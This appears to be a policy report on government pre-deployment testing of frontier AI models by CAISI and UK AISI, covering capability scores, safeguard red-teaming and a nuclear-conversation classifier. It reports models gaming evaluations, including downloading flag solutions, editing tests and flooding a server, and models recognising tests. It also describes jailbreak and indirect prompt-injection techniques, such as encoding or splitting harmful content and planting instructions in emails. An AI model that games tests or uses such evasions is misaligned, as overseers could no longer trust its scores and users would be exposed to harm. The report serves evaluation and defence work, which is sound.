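| "Apprentice" hacking tasks (UK AISI) | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| Improving machine-learning models (CAISI) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| Software engineering (UK AISI) | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning (UK AISI) | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

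An "apprentice" task is one that UK AISI's experts thought would need the skills of someone with one to three years in cybersecurity. On the machine-learning tasks, the agent scored 0% if it made no improvement and 100% if it matched the best improvement by humans.

#### How to read the hacking scores

Each hacking score is the share of challenges a model solved at least once in ten attempts, a measure called Pass@10. The measure suits hacking because an attacker can keep trying and will know when an attempt has worked. But it can make an unreliable model look strong. If a model has a 10% chance of solving a challenge on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in ten is 1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 65%. On CAISI's challenges, o1 scored 45% by Pass@10 but 34.5% when the testers averaged over single attempts.

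Most of o1's lead on these challenges came from three cryptography problems that no other model solved. o1 solved one in all ten attempts, another in three and the last in one. No model solved any of the 16 challenges that had taken the fastest human team more than 75 minutes. Models have become much better since then, so these results are of little use for judging current ones.

The samples were also small. On CAISI's 40 challenges, o1's score has a standard error of 8 percentage points. The standard error measures how much the score might change with a different selection of challenges. UK AISI's test of Claude had 14 apprentice tasks. By the usual formula, √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), a score of 36% on 14 tasks has a standard error of about 13 points. Claude's lead of 36% to 29% over its predecessor is a difference of one task, so it is weak evidence that the new model was better.

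The results for Claude also changed between the two reports. UK AISI gave the upgraded model 36% on apprentice tasks in November and 46% in December, when it counted 13 such tasks instead of 14. Claude scored 57% on CAISI's machine-learning tasks in November, but in December NIST gave the best comparison model's score as 49%, although it listed the upgraded Claude as a comparison model for the exercise. Chance or changes in the agent software could explain these differences. The o1 report also gives two figures for o1's score on apprentice tasks, 46% in its overview and 36% in its results, and NIST's summary uses the lower one. Small differences between models in such tests are therefore not very reliable.

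#### Biology

CAISI asked the models questions from LAB-Bench, a public collection of multiple-choice questions about practical biology. It used five of the eight sets, 1,166 questions, and compared the models' answers with those of experts with doctorates. Claude did clearly worse than the experts on planning how to copy DNA, correcting laboratory procedures and interpreting figures. It roughly matched them on reading tables. It did slightly better than them on questions about DNA and protein sequences, but only with software for analysing sequences. o1 performed about as well as the best comparison models, and the software helped it too. UK AISI ran its own biology tests but did not publish the results.

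None of CAISI's questions concerned weapons. The testers measured skill at ordinary research, which overlaps with the skills an attacker needs, and left out knowledge of plainly dangerous activities. They also acknowledged that a model can eliminate wrong answers in a multiple-choice test without understanding the subject. They recommended uplift studies to find out how much a model helps someone in a laboratory. Two years later, on 24 November 2026, CAISI published draft guidance on measuring uplift, with comments open until 22 February 2027, as NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced.

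#### Stated limits

Both reports warn against taking the results as a sign that a model is safe or fit for release. The testers had little time and spent much less on each task than a human expert would have cost. UK AISI tested o1 with only one agent design and said it could not determine the upper limit of the model's abilities. Few of its hacking tasks were hard enough to reveal that limit. Two were at expert level, and none required the skills of government hackers.

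### What companies and CAISI have disclosed since

Since the o1 report, CAISI has published far less about unreleased American models than about Chinese ones. It reported more than 40 completed evaluations by May 2026 without listing the models or their scores. The total shows that testing had become routine, but not how thorough it was, because a two-day check and a two-month investigation could each count as one evaluation.

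Companies' system cards, which describe a model's abilities and risks, do not fill this gap. OpenAI mentioned the American and British tests in its card for o1 but left out their results. The section on third-party assessments in Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.1 system card addendum*, from August 2025, takes up less than a page. Such cards show that outsiders examined the model, but not necessarily what they found or what the company changed in response.

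CAISI has been more open about Chinese models. In 2026 it and UK AISI jointly tested Kimi K3, a model by the Chinese company Moonshot. NIST reported that Kimi K3 did better than Z.ai's GLM-5.2 in their preliminary hacking tests, and that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations. CAISI has political instructions to do such work. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026), a set of slides from March, lists the agency's assignments, which include publishing, "as appropriate", evaluations of Chinese models for censorship and agreement with Communist Party talking points. CAISI also has no partner whose trade secrets it must protect when it tests these models.

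The administration reduced disclosure further in June 2026 when it halted CAISI's publications. Officials have also declined to produce key documents on the broader voluntary testing framework, even though they had reached an agreement with the nonprofit Protect Democracy Project after it sued for the records, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

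UK AISI, which had worked with CAISI on the 2024 reports, had trouble getting access to new models in September 2026. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to let UK AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. Two weeks later, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cited reports that UK AISI would not get to test new models from either company. Such refusals need not be permanent, since a developer in a voluntary arrangement can still let testers examine its next model. But they could weaken American testing as well, because in 2024 UK AISI supplied the private hacking and software tasks, while CAISI's published results relied on public ones.

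### Models that cheat

In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, a late 2025 study on CAISI's blog, Hamin and Edelman looked through the centre's past tests for models that had scored well by taking shortcuts. They built an AI tool to search the records, and people checked every successful case it found. They define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the testers built it, whether or not the model breaks an explicit rule or intends to deceive anyone.

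Hamin and Edelman distinguish "solution contamination", in which the model gets hold of the answer, from "grader gaming", in which it satisfies the scoring program without doing the task. They found both:

| Set of tasks | What the model did | Share of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking) | Found the flag or a written solution online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | Looked up a later version of the program | 0.1% |
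| SWE-bench Verified | Satisfied the automatic checks without a real repair | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (exploiting known flaws) | Crashed the server by another method | 4.8% |

Cybench is the set of 40 public challenges that CAISI had used to test Claude and o1. Many come from old competitions, and contestants have posted solutions online. OpenAI's GPT-5 downloaded one of these solutions, searched it for text in the format of a flag and submitted what it found. NIST's *Examples of cheating in CAISI’s agent evaluations* reports that CAISI found three such successes by GPT-5 and one by OpenAI's o3, but none by the older or less capable models it had tested.

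The case from CVE-Bench is harder to classify. GPT-4o was supposed to exploit a particular flaw that would send a server into an endless loop. Instead, it sent the server an endless stream of random data until it stopped responding. The scoring program checked only whether the server had stopped, so it recorded a success. Crashing a server is a real form of attack, so the result does show one way a model might cause harm. But flooding a server with data takes much less skill than exploiting a flaw in a program, and a defender who relied on the score would prepare for the wrong threat.

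These rates are lower bounds, because the search tool may have missed cases. Unsuccessful attempts were much more common. All 14 models in one comparison tried at least once to guess a Cybench flag from clues in the task, and some did so in most of their attempts, but no guess succeeded. Several models edited the tests used to check their software repairs, which also failed because the scoring program restored the original tests before scoring.

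NIST's *Background* to the CAISI study includes two results from other researchers who found larger effects. Scale AI found models looking up answers online, and when it blocked a website that hosted many of the questions, their scores fell by about 15%. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic built tasks that no model could solve honestly. Some leading models cheated on most of them, and more capable models generally cheated more often. CAISI's low rates from 2025 are therefore a poor guide to how often a current model would cheat.

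Hamin and Edelman recommend that testers read the records of each test, close loopholes in the tasks and give the model clear rules. Cutting off the internet would stop a model from looking up solutions, but the test may then underestimate what an attacker could do, since a real hacker would have internet access. CAISI had allowed access in its software tests so that agents could install the programs they needed. CAISI has also drafted wider guidance on automatic tests of language models and took comments on it until 31 March 2026, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*.

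### Models that recognise a test

A test is also misleading if the model behaves differently when there are signs that it is being tested. For example, a model might refuse to help with a pathogen when the request looks like a test question but help when a user describes ordinary laboratory work. Testers would then wrongly conclude that its refusals work. If a model deliberately does badly in what looks like a test of dangerous abilities, testers will underestimate those abilities.

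Many test tasks are easy to recognise. In one of its standard prompts in 2024, UK AISI told the model that a flag was hidden at a certain web address and asked whether it could find the flag. Hardly anyone would write this outside a competition or a test. In CAISI's study, models tried to guess flags, which suggests that they recognise the format, since a guess makes sense only if there is a flag to find. Some models also recognise safety evaluations, which is very different from recognising a puzzle. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes told its testers it thought they were testing it.

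Cheating leaves traces that testers can find, such as a downloaded solution, but a model may recognise a test without leaving any. Testers can search the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, but finding none doesn't prove that the model would act the same way outside the test. They can also write more realistic tasks, or run the same task with and without obvious signs of a test and compare the results. Records of real use after release provide another check, though a developer may be reluctant to share them. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, urged NIST to speed up work on methods for dealing with this problem, according to a description of its submission in *All Governance Papers*, published by Apollo.

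### NIST's AI Technology Evaluation

In July 2026 NIST launched a platform that addresses one source of inflated scores, a model's exposure to test questions during training. Developers train models on huge amounts of text from the internet. If that text includes a public test and its answers, the model can reproduce the answers without being able to solve a new problem of the same kind. Cutting the model's internet connection during the test does not prevent this, because the model has already learned the answers.

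The platform, called the AI Technology Evaluation (AITE), uses unpublished data. An organisation gives NIST the data and a task, and a developer submits a model. NIST tests the model on the data in a closed environment and publishes the score. The organisation learns how well leading models do its work, and the developer can compare its model with others but does not see the questions. According to NIST's *FAQs*, NIST protects both the data and the models as controlled unclassified information, a category for sensitive government material that is not secret.

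A separate division of NIST runs the platform, not CAISI, and it has little to do so far with dangerous capabilities. Defense One's *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (2026) describes its focus as safety analysis, but the three initial tests measure whether models can interpret images for useful purposes:

- **Quantum dots**, tiny structures that can hold single electrons. The model looks at a measurement and estimates the probability that it shows one dot, two or none. There are 641 trials.
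- **Human genetics.** The model looks at an image of a small region of the genome and decides whether a list of genetic variants in it is correct. There are 10,000 trials.
- **Public safety.** The model looks at three frames from a video and decides whether they show an emergency. There are 3,000 trials.

In the genetics test, NIST averages the two error rates, so a model that rejects 4% of the correct lists and accepts 10% of the faulty ones would score 7%. Lower scores are better. In the public safety test, NIST weights the errors, so a missed emergency can count for more or less than a false alarm. NIST's *AITE Overview* gives the number of trials and the measure for each test.

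Secret questions would also be useful in tests of hacking or biology, and CAISI already uses some private tasks in its version of CVE-Bench. But if testers send the questions to a model on the developer's own servers, the company could keep a copy and train its next model on them. Outsiders also can't check secret tasks for loopholes. NIST reports that users of the public SWE-bench Verified found a loophole when they noticed agents looking up later changes to a program in its stored history. Even with secret questions, a model can exploit a carelessly written scoring program or recognise that it is being tested.

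AITE is at an early stage. It opened with three tests and results from one model, which its website lists as "Example Model 1". NIST cautions against expecting a model's scores on so few tasks to carry over to new ones. In its road map, NIST (2026) plans to expand AITE in four phases to hundreds of tasks, including some with sensitive operational data.

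## Joint research on safeguards

Research on a safeguard should lead to a repair, unlike a capability evaluation, which produces a score. The testers first learn how the developer built the safeguard, then look for ways around it and report what they find privately to the developer. The developer changes the safeguard and the testers attack the new version, a cycle that may continue for months. UK AISI says the work is meant to help governments understand the risks of AI and help leading developers make their systems more secure.

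Testers can keep the questions in a capability evaluation secret, but to get a safeguard repaired they have to give the developer the details of a successful attack, because engineers need to reproduce a fault to fix it. A good repair also stops variations on the attack without causing many more false alarms, so someone has to check both.

Government red teams are especially interested in universal jailbreaks. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about UK AISI's red-teaming, Davies describes a universal jailbreak as a recipe that a user can apply repeatedly to get accurate harmful information. Someone making a weapon would need answers to many questions, so a jailbreak that works on only one is much less useful.

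On 12 September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each published an account of its work on safeguards with CAISI and UK AISI. These seem to be the fullest public descriptions of such joint research so far.

### The security of ChatGPT Agent

OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent in July 2025. It can use a web browser on a remote computer, run code and read files from services that the user has connected, such as Google Drive, according to OpenAI's system card. An agent that goes wrong while logged in to the user's accounts can do harm directly, whereas the user can ignore a bad answer from an ordinary chatbot.

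Early access to ChatGPT Agent helped CAISI's team learn how OpenAI had built the system. The team, which included specialists in cybersecurity and AI agents, then attacked the released product. In *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), OpenAI reports that CAISI found two new security flaws. In some circumstances, a skilled attacker could have used them to control the computers the agent could reach during a session and to impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in.

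CAISI at first thought the two flaws were useless to an attacker because of ChatGPT Agent's other protections. It then combined the flaws with agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the agent reads. The combined attack worked about half the time. A conventional security reviewer might have dismissed the flaws as harmless, and a jailbreak specialist might have missed them. CAISI also used ChatGPT Agent itself to help look for the flaws.

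CAISI reported the attack immediately, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. OpenAI did not say what it had changed in the design, whether CAISI attacked the product again after the fix, or how long the flaws had existed. The product was already on sale, so some users may have been exposed until the fix.

### OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse

OpenAI also described work by UK AISI, which in May 2025 began trying to bypass the safeguards meant to stop people from using OpenAI's models to cause biological harm, including those in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. The work continued through the release of both products, in July and August.

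OpenAI gave the British testers an early copy of the product, prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models with some protections removed, and its internal rules on biological misuse. The testers could switch off individual defences to test the others separately. They could also read the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations, to see why a monitor had let a harmful message through. OpenAI exempted their accounts from the bans that normally follow repeated attempts at misuse.

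UK AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports. Some described universal jailbreaks that got past the monitors, and others described configuration faults that let harmful material into or out of the product without triggering moderation. OpenAI changed the product, corrected how it enforced its rules and trained some classifiers further. It then tested its improved monitors against the jailbreaks. OpenAI does not say how long it took to fix the problems in any single report, but the two teams met about once a week, and OpenAI built special configurations to help UK AISI follow up its findings.

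According to OpenAI, UK AISI concluded that the full system had become substantially stronger. By the end, testers could still find universal attacks, but they needed sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings while developing the attacks. A real attacker would probably lose their account before finishing, provided OpenAI's staff and software acted on the warnings in time.

OpenAI also points out that the testers found some failures that an outsider would have had much more trouble finding, so not every reported failure was one that criminals were about to exploit. But a developer can't count on its design staying secret, and a defence that withstands attackers who know how it works has a margin of safety against less informed attackers.

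### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic's account concerns Constitutional Classifiers, which check what a user sends to a model and what the model writes back. Anthropic writes a "constitution", a list of the kinds of content it permits and forbids. A language model uses the list to produce many example conversations, and Anthropic trains the classifiers on them. If a new danger appears, the company can change the list and generate new examples. Human red teams had spent more than 3,000 hours on an early system of this kind without finding a universal jailbreak. The government testers found several in later versions, which they knew far more about.

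CAISI and UK AISI tested the classifiers on models including Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, before and after release. Anthropic gave them prototypes of the safeguards and a range of models, from completely unprotected to fully protected. It also gave them descriptions of the architecture, a record of known weaknesses and its detailed rules on forbidden content. The testers could see the classifiers' scores as they worked, so they could tell whether a change to a message made it look more or less suspicious. An ordinary attacker learns only whether the system blocked the message.

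False statements in a conversation sometimes fooled the early classifiers. The classifiers also missed harmful content that the testers had disguised, encoded or split into harmless-looking pieces. The testers built software that improved a weak jailbreak step by step until it worked well.

Anthropic patched the weakness involving false statements and improved its detection of disguised content. After one universal jailbreak, the company decided that patching only that attack would still allow similar ones, so it rebuilt the architecture of its safeguards to address the whole class of attacks. It didn't describe the new architecture.

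Anthropic gave no repair times, although it said the teams were in contact every day during critical phases. Rebuilding an architecture presumably takes much longer than the one business day OpenAI needed for ChatGPT Agent. When Anthropic published its account, it was still using a jailbreak from the testers' software to improve its defences, so at least one repair was unfinished. Anthropic also didn't separate CAISI's findings from UK AISI's, so outsiders can't tell how much the American testers contributed.

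### Hostile instructions in the material an agent reads

CAISI had studied agent hijacking before it tested ChatGPT Agent. Hijacking is possible because a language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and any documents as one body of text, with no reliable barrier between them. If a user asks an agent to summarise the day's email, and one message contains an instruction to send the user's files to a stranger, the agent may treat that instruction as part of its task. Researchers also call this indirect prompt injection, to distinguish it from direct injection, in which the attacker types to the model.

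In January 2025 the centre published experiments on an agent that used the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of the models most resistant to hijacking. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes how the staff used AgentDojo, a public test created at the university ETH Zurich. AgentDojo simulates an office, a travel service, a bank and the messaging service Slack. In each scenario the agent has a legitimate task but encounters text containing instructions for a harmful one.

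The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. CAISI and UK AISI then developed new attacks specifically for this model using some of the office tasks, and tested them on others they had set aside. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments, so a real attacker might not need to know much about the agent's environment. A developer relying on the original test would have thought its agent far safer than it was.

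CAISI also added more serious harms to the test: running an untrusted program, stealing large amounts of data and sending personalised fraudulent emails. It frequently got the agent to do each one. CAISI published its improvements to AgentDojo for others to use.

Repeating the attacks also raised their average success rate. Across a set of five harmful tasks, it rose from 57% with one attempt to 80% when CAISI tried each attack 25 times. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, 25 attempts would almost always include a success, but the average was only 80%, so some of the attacks must have failed nearly every time. CAISI recommended looking at each task separately, because an average gives equal weight to a harmless email and the theft of someone's files.

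### Public red-teaming competitions

A small government team can only think of so many attacks. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security, runs public competitions in which anyone can attack leading models for prize money. UK AISI and AI developers sponsor them, and CAISI has helped with two whose organisers published detailed results:

| | March–April 2025 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 22 | 13 |
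| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Attempts | 1.8 million | 272,000 |
| Successful attacks | Over 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |

In the spring competition, participants tried to make agents leak private information, produce prohibited content, adopt harmful aims or take forbidden actions. CAISI coordinated the judging with UK AISI. Software judged each entry first, and human experts could settle appeals.

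*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that participants made every model break its rules in every type of scenario. Attacks hidden in outside material succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly to the agent. Each session could include many attempts, so these rates are higher than the success rate per attempt, which was roughly 3%.

The later competition focused on hidden instructions and was harder, because an attacker usually had to make the agent do something harmful and keep the user from noticing. For example, the agent might mark an important email as read and then leave it out of an ordinary-looking summary for the user. The scenarios covered agents that use software tools, write code or operate a computer through its screen.

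Staff from CAISI, UK AISI, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta co-authored *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which measured how often these attacks succeed. Success rates ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds, and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all of them. Even a 0.5% rate could be a serious risk for an agent that reads thousands of outside documents, because an attacker with 200 independent attempts would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

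The organisers then tried 2,679 of the successful attacks on other models. Attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. None of the tested attacks that had beaten Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Claude Opus 4.5. One participant produced nearly identical attacks that worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that training a model to resist hijacking is not enough. They recommend designs that limit what an agent may do and keep untrusted text from controlling its actions.

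More capable models were not reliably safer. The correlation between a model's score on a hard science test and its vulnerability was weak and not statistically significant. Differences between developers mattered more, which suggests that companies can improve security by working on it directly.

The success rates are a poor estimate of how often real attacks would work. Participants could see the agent's conversation and knew which action they had to cause, and real attackers usually have neither advantage. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call the rates an upper bound for attacks with a single exchange. That seems too strong, since the rates average over participants of very different skill, and a patient expert might do much better. Most of the models also ran with their extended reasoning turned off, which may have changed how easily attackers could fool them.

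CAISI helped design the analysis and received data on the participants' strategies so that it could improve its own tests, according to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, lists five more rounds of the competition between the start of 2026 and August, and names CAISI as a partner. Gray Swan has also started a three-week contest to attack agent products as companies sell them, sponsored by Reflection and other developers.

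### Safeguards in 2026

The best-documented safeguard repair of 2026 began when Amazon researchers reported a way to make Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. After learning of the report, the government imposed the export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June, three days after their release.

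Anthropic disputed how serious the bypass was, reporting in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested could write the same code. It still worked with the government to train a new classifier, which blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, so the repair took at most 18 days. Anthropic had suspended both models for all users during that time, which gave it a much stronger incentive to make the repair than a testing agreement does.

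The new classifier also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Fable 5 passes blocked requests to a less capable model, so a false alarm gives the user a worse answer. Developers can sometimes reduce this problem later. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update that cut these transfers for biology questions by about 85%. The update is an improvement overall only if it lets through few additional dangerous requests.

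After the dispute, Anthropic promised to give government testers earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards. It also promised to tell the government about significant jailbreaks and let it test the fixes. These promises cover most of the cycle that CAISI and UK AISI had gone through with the Constitutional Classifiers.

Breaking the best safeguards now takes much more work than it did in early 2025. In December 2025 UK AISI reported that the time its experts needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours, roughly a 40-fold increase, though every system it had tested was still vulnerable (UKTN, 2025). In July 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI estimated the cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. It found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol costing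 less than about $14,000 (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were cheaper to break, and costs differed more than a hundredfold between models.

OpenAI has since reported that, in its tests of jailbreaks for hacking, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) credits the improvement to new training methods and a programme of internal and external jailbreak testing. The company also runs regression tests, trying old jailbreaks on each new model to check that earlier weaknesses haven't come back. An attacker who gets past the model's refusals still has to get past separate classifiers.

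Hidden instructions are still a harder problem than direct attacks. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks but on 3.77% of attacks placed in content that an agent processes. The two figures are only roughly comparable because OpenAI used a different set of attacks for each. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as significantly more resistant to prompt injection than Sol.

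The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, found much weaker protection when its staff posed as ordinary users of Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini in spring 2026. GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) reports that two of the services gave information for a bombing and two for an attack on the electrical grid. Getting the information took less than 12 hours in each case. The safeguards responded, for example by refusing requests or suspending accounts, but the investigators got past them with common techniques.

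GAO did its tests before Anthropic released Fable 5 and OpenAI released Astra, so newer models may do better. The subjects tested may also explain part of the difference. Companies have put much of their effort into safeguards against biological weapons and hacking, and a classifier trained to recognise those dangers won't necessarily detect someone planning a bombing. In joint research the developer and the testers agree on what to examine, whereas covert testers can try whatever a criminal might try but don't have engineers ready to fix what they find.

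### Which flaws become public

Most of what the public knows about these repairs comes from the companies that made them. NIST's three-paragraph announcement, *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (September 2025), refers readers to the companies' blog posts and adds no findings of its own. Critics can reasonably object that a company reporting on its own repairs will describe the flaws it has fixed and omit the others. Readers of OpenAI's account learn that UK AISI sent more than a dozen reports, but can't tell how many of the weaknesses were still unfixed when OpenAI published it.

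The objection doesn't hold in every case. Anthropic mentioned a jailbreak that it was still working on. In 2026 UK AISI disclosed that it had found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in six hours. The Decoder reported that OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but that UK AISI could not verify the final repair. UK AISI could disclose this because it publishes some of its own results. If OpenAI had been the only source, readers might have learned about the update but not that the final repair was unverified.

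Companies reply that publishing a flaw before it is fixed would help attackers, and they are clearly right about the details of an attack. Security researchers have long handled this by telling the maker before they tell the public. Jailbreaks are harder to handle than most software flaws, because a fix may stop only some versions of an attack and the same attack may work on other models. In the later Gray Swan competition, attacks that beat the strongest model often beat the others too, so publishing one as soon as the first model was fixed could have exposed users of a dozen others.

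In July 2026 Anthropic published a draft scale for the severity of jailbreaks, which it is developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale adds up scores for how much new ability an attacker gains, how many tasks the technique works on, how easy it is to use and how easily an attacker could find it. A technique that a trusted person keeps confidential can score zero for ease of discovery. This makes sense as an estimate of immediate risk, since fewer people can use an unknown technique. But a company could then lower a flaw's rating by keeping it secret instead of fixing it, which would leave the model just as vulnerable. The draft allows assessors to raise a rating that seems too low.

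A developer can disclose a good deal without helping attackers. Dziemian and colleagues named every model and gave the success rate of attacks against it, but published only 95 of the attacks. All 95 were against an open-weight model, and none had worked on a closed model. Each participating developer privately received the attacks on its own models and on open-weight models, while CAISI and UK AISI received the full set. GAO instead described what happened on each service without naming it.

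Companies could publish the number of serious flaws that government testers reported, the dates of each report and repair, and whether the testers attacked the repaired version. None of this would reveal how to get past a safeguard. OpenAI's account gives one repair time, for ChatGPT Agent, and Anthropic's gives none.

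## Work with nuclear experts and national laboratories

Anthropic could write its own list of forbidden content for the Constitutional Classifiers because much of the underlying science is in published journals, and the company can hire people who know it. Doing the same for nuclear weapons is harder because much of the knowledge needed to judge a chatbot's answers is classified.

The people who have that knowledge work for the Department of Energy's National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) and for laboratories such as Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, which design the weapons and also employ biologists. The department's two best-documented safeguard research projects are a classifier for nuclear conversations, built with Anthropic, and an experiment with OpenAI on whether a chatbot helps beginners in a biology laboratory.

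### Why a company can't check the answers itself

Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, information about the design of nuclear weapons is secret until the government declassifies it, even if a private person worked it out. A chatbot could therefore produce secret information without a leak, by correctly combining published physics.

Asking a government expert to check a chatbot's answers about nuclear weapons can reveal secrets. If a chatbot gives three different dimensions for the same part of a bomb, and a government physicist tells an engineer which one is right, the engineer has learned a secret. Government testers in other fields give developers the details of successful attacks, but a nuclear weapons specialist who did that might be breaking the law.

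In its December 2024 system card for o1, OpenAI judged that the model could not give meaningful help with nuclear weapons, but acknowledged that it had used no classified information and that a full assessment would require the Department of Energy.

Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that NNSA staff began red-teaming Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024. They later moved on to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in a pilot programme due to run until February 2025. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment. There, specialists can include classified details in their questions and check the replies against what they know, without sending classified information to a company's ordinary servers.

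Some of Anthropic's employees have security clearances, according to Anthropic's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), a lawsuit against the government. But clearances solve only part of the problem, because an employee who learns a secret can't write it into a filter that runs on commercial computers, or explain to colleagues without clearance why the filter should block a particular question.

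Neither the NNSA nor Anthropic appears to have published what the red team found. Outsiders don't know whether any version of Claude gave an answer that worried the specialists.

### How the NNSA and Anthropic built the classifier

After a year of red-teaming, Anthropic and the NNSA began to work on a safeguard, which Anthropic announced in August 2025. The NNSA had used its tests to write a list of indicators that distinguish worrying conversations about weapons development from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that allowed it to share the list with Anthropic's staff.

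Anthropic hasn't published the indicators. In principle, an indicator can describe a suspicious line of questioning without containing the correct answer. Anthropic's policy and safeguards teams turned the indicators into a classifier that labels conversations as they happen.

The NNSA could not share classified examples for testing the tool, and Anthropic did not want to give a security agency its customers' conversations, so they used synthetic ones. The NNSA supplied some example prompts, which Anthropic used to generate several hundred more, some worrying and some harmless. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the number at more than 300 and quotes a spokesperson explaining that the company avoided real conversations to protect privacy.

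Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, which checked whether the scores matched the correct labels. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier, and the two organizations repeated the process.

This arrangement protected both sides' information, but it made the test easier than real use. The NNSA's knowledge shaped both the classifier and the examples used to test it, so if the specialists had overlooked a route to a weapon, the test would probably have missed it too. Anthropic also hasn't said whether it held back some prompts for a final test. If it adjusted the classifier on the same prompts it used for the published score, that score is probably too high.

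### What the error rates mean

The classifier detected 94.8% of the worrying prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, it labelled 96.2% of the prompts correctly.

These three figures also imply roughly how many prompts were harmless. All the errors were worrying prompts that went undetected, so the overall error rate (3.8%) equals the miss rate for worrying prompts (5.2%) multiplied by their share of the test. That share is 3.8 ÷ 5.2, or about 73%. If there were 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless.

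Eighty harmless conversations are too few to establish that the classifier's false-alarm rate is very low. A classifier that wrongly flagged 3.7% of harmless conversations would still have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 80, because 0.963<sup>80</sup> is about 0.05. The test result is therefore consistent with a false-alarm rate of zero, 0.1% or even 2%.

The difference matters because nearly all conversations about nuclear subjects are harmless. Suppose that people have a million such conversations and 100 of them, or one in 10,000, are real attempts to get help with a weapon. (Nobody has published the true share.) If *d* is the detection rate, *f* the false-alarm rate and *s* the share of dangerous conversations, the share of flagged conversations that are really dangerous is

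*ds* ÷ (*ds* + *f*(1 − *s*)).

At the published detection rate, the classifier would catch about 95 of the 100. How many harmless conversations it would flag along with them depends almost entirely on *f*:

| False-alarm rate | Harmless conversations flagged | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (the test result) | 0 | 100% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 49% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 9% |
| 1% | 10,000 | 0.9% |
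| 3.7% | 37,000 | 0.3% |

If the published rates held exactly, every flag would be correct. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, which the test can't rule out, more than 99 of every 100 flags would be mistakes. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.01%, Anthropic would need about 30,000 harmless test conversations with no false alarms.

### The classifier in live use

By August 2025 Anthropic was running the classifier on a percentage of Claude's traffic, as an experimental addition to its other safeguards. The classifier soon produced false alarms when events in the Middle East brought nuclear weapons into the news, flagging some conversations that were only about those events.

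Anthropic caught these mistakes with a second step called hierarchical summarisation. The system reviews several flagged conversations together, and the extra context showed that the users were discussing current events. In the example with a false-alarm rate of 1%, a second step that cleared 99% of the false alarms and kept every real case would leave about 100 mistakes alongside 95 real attempts, few enough for staff to read. Anthropic has not published how many conversations the classifier flagged in live use or how many of those flags were mistakes.

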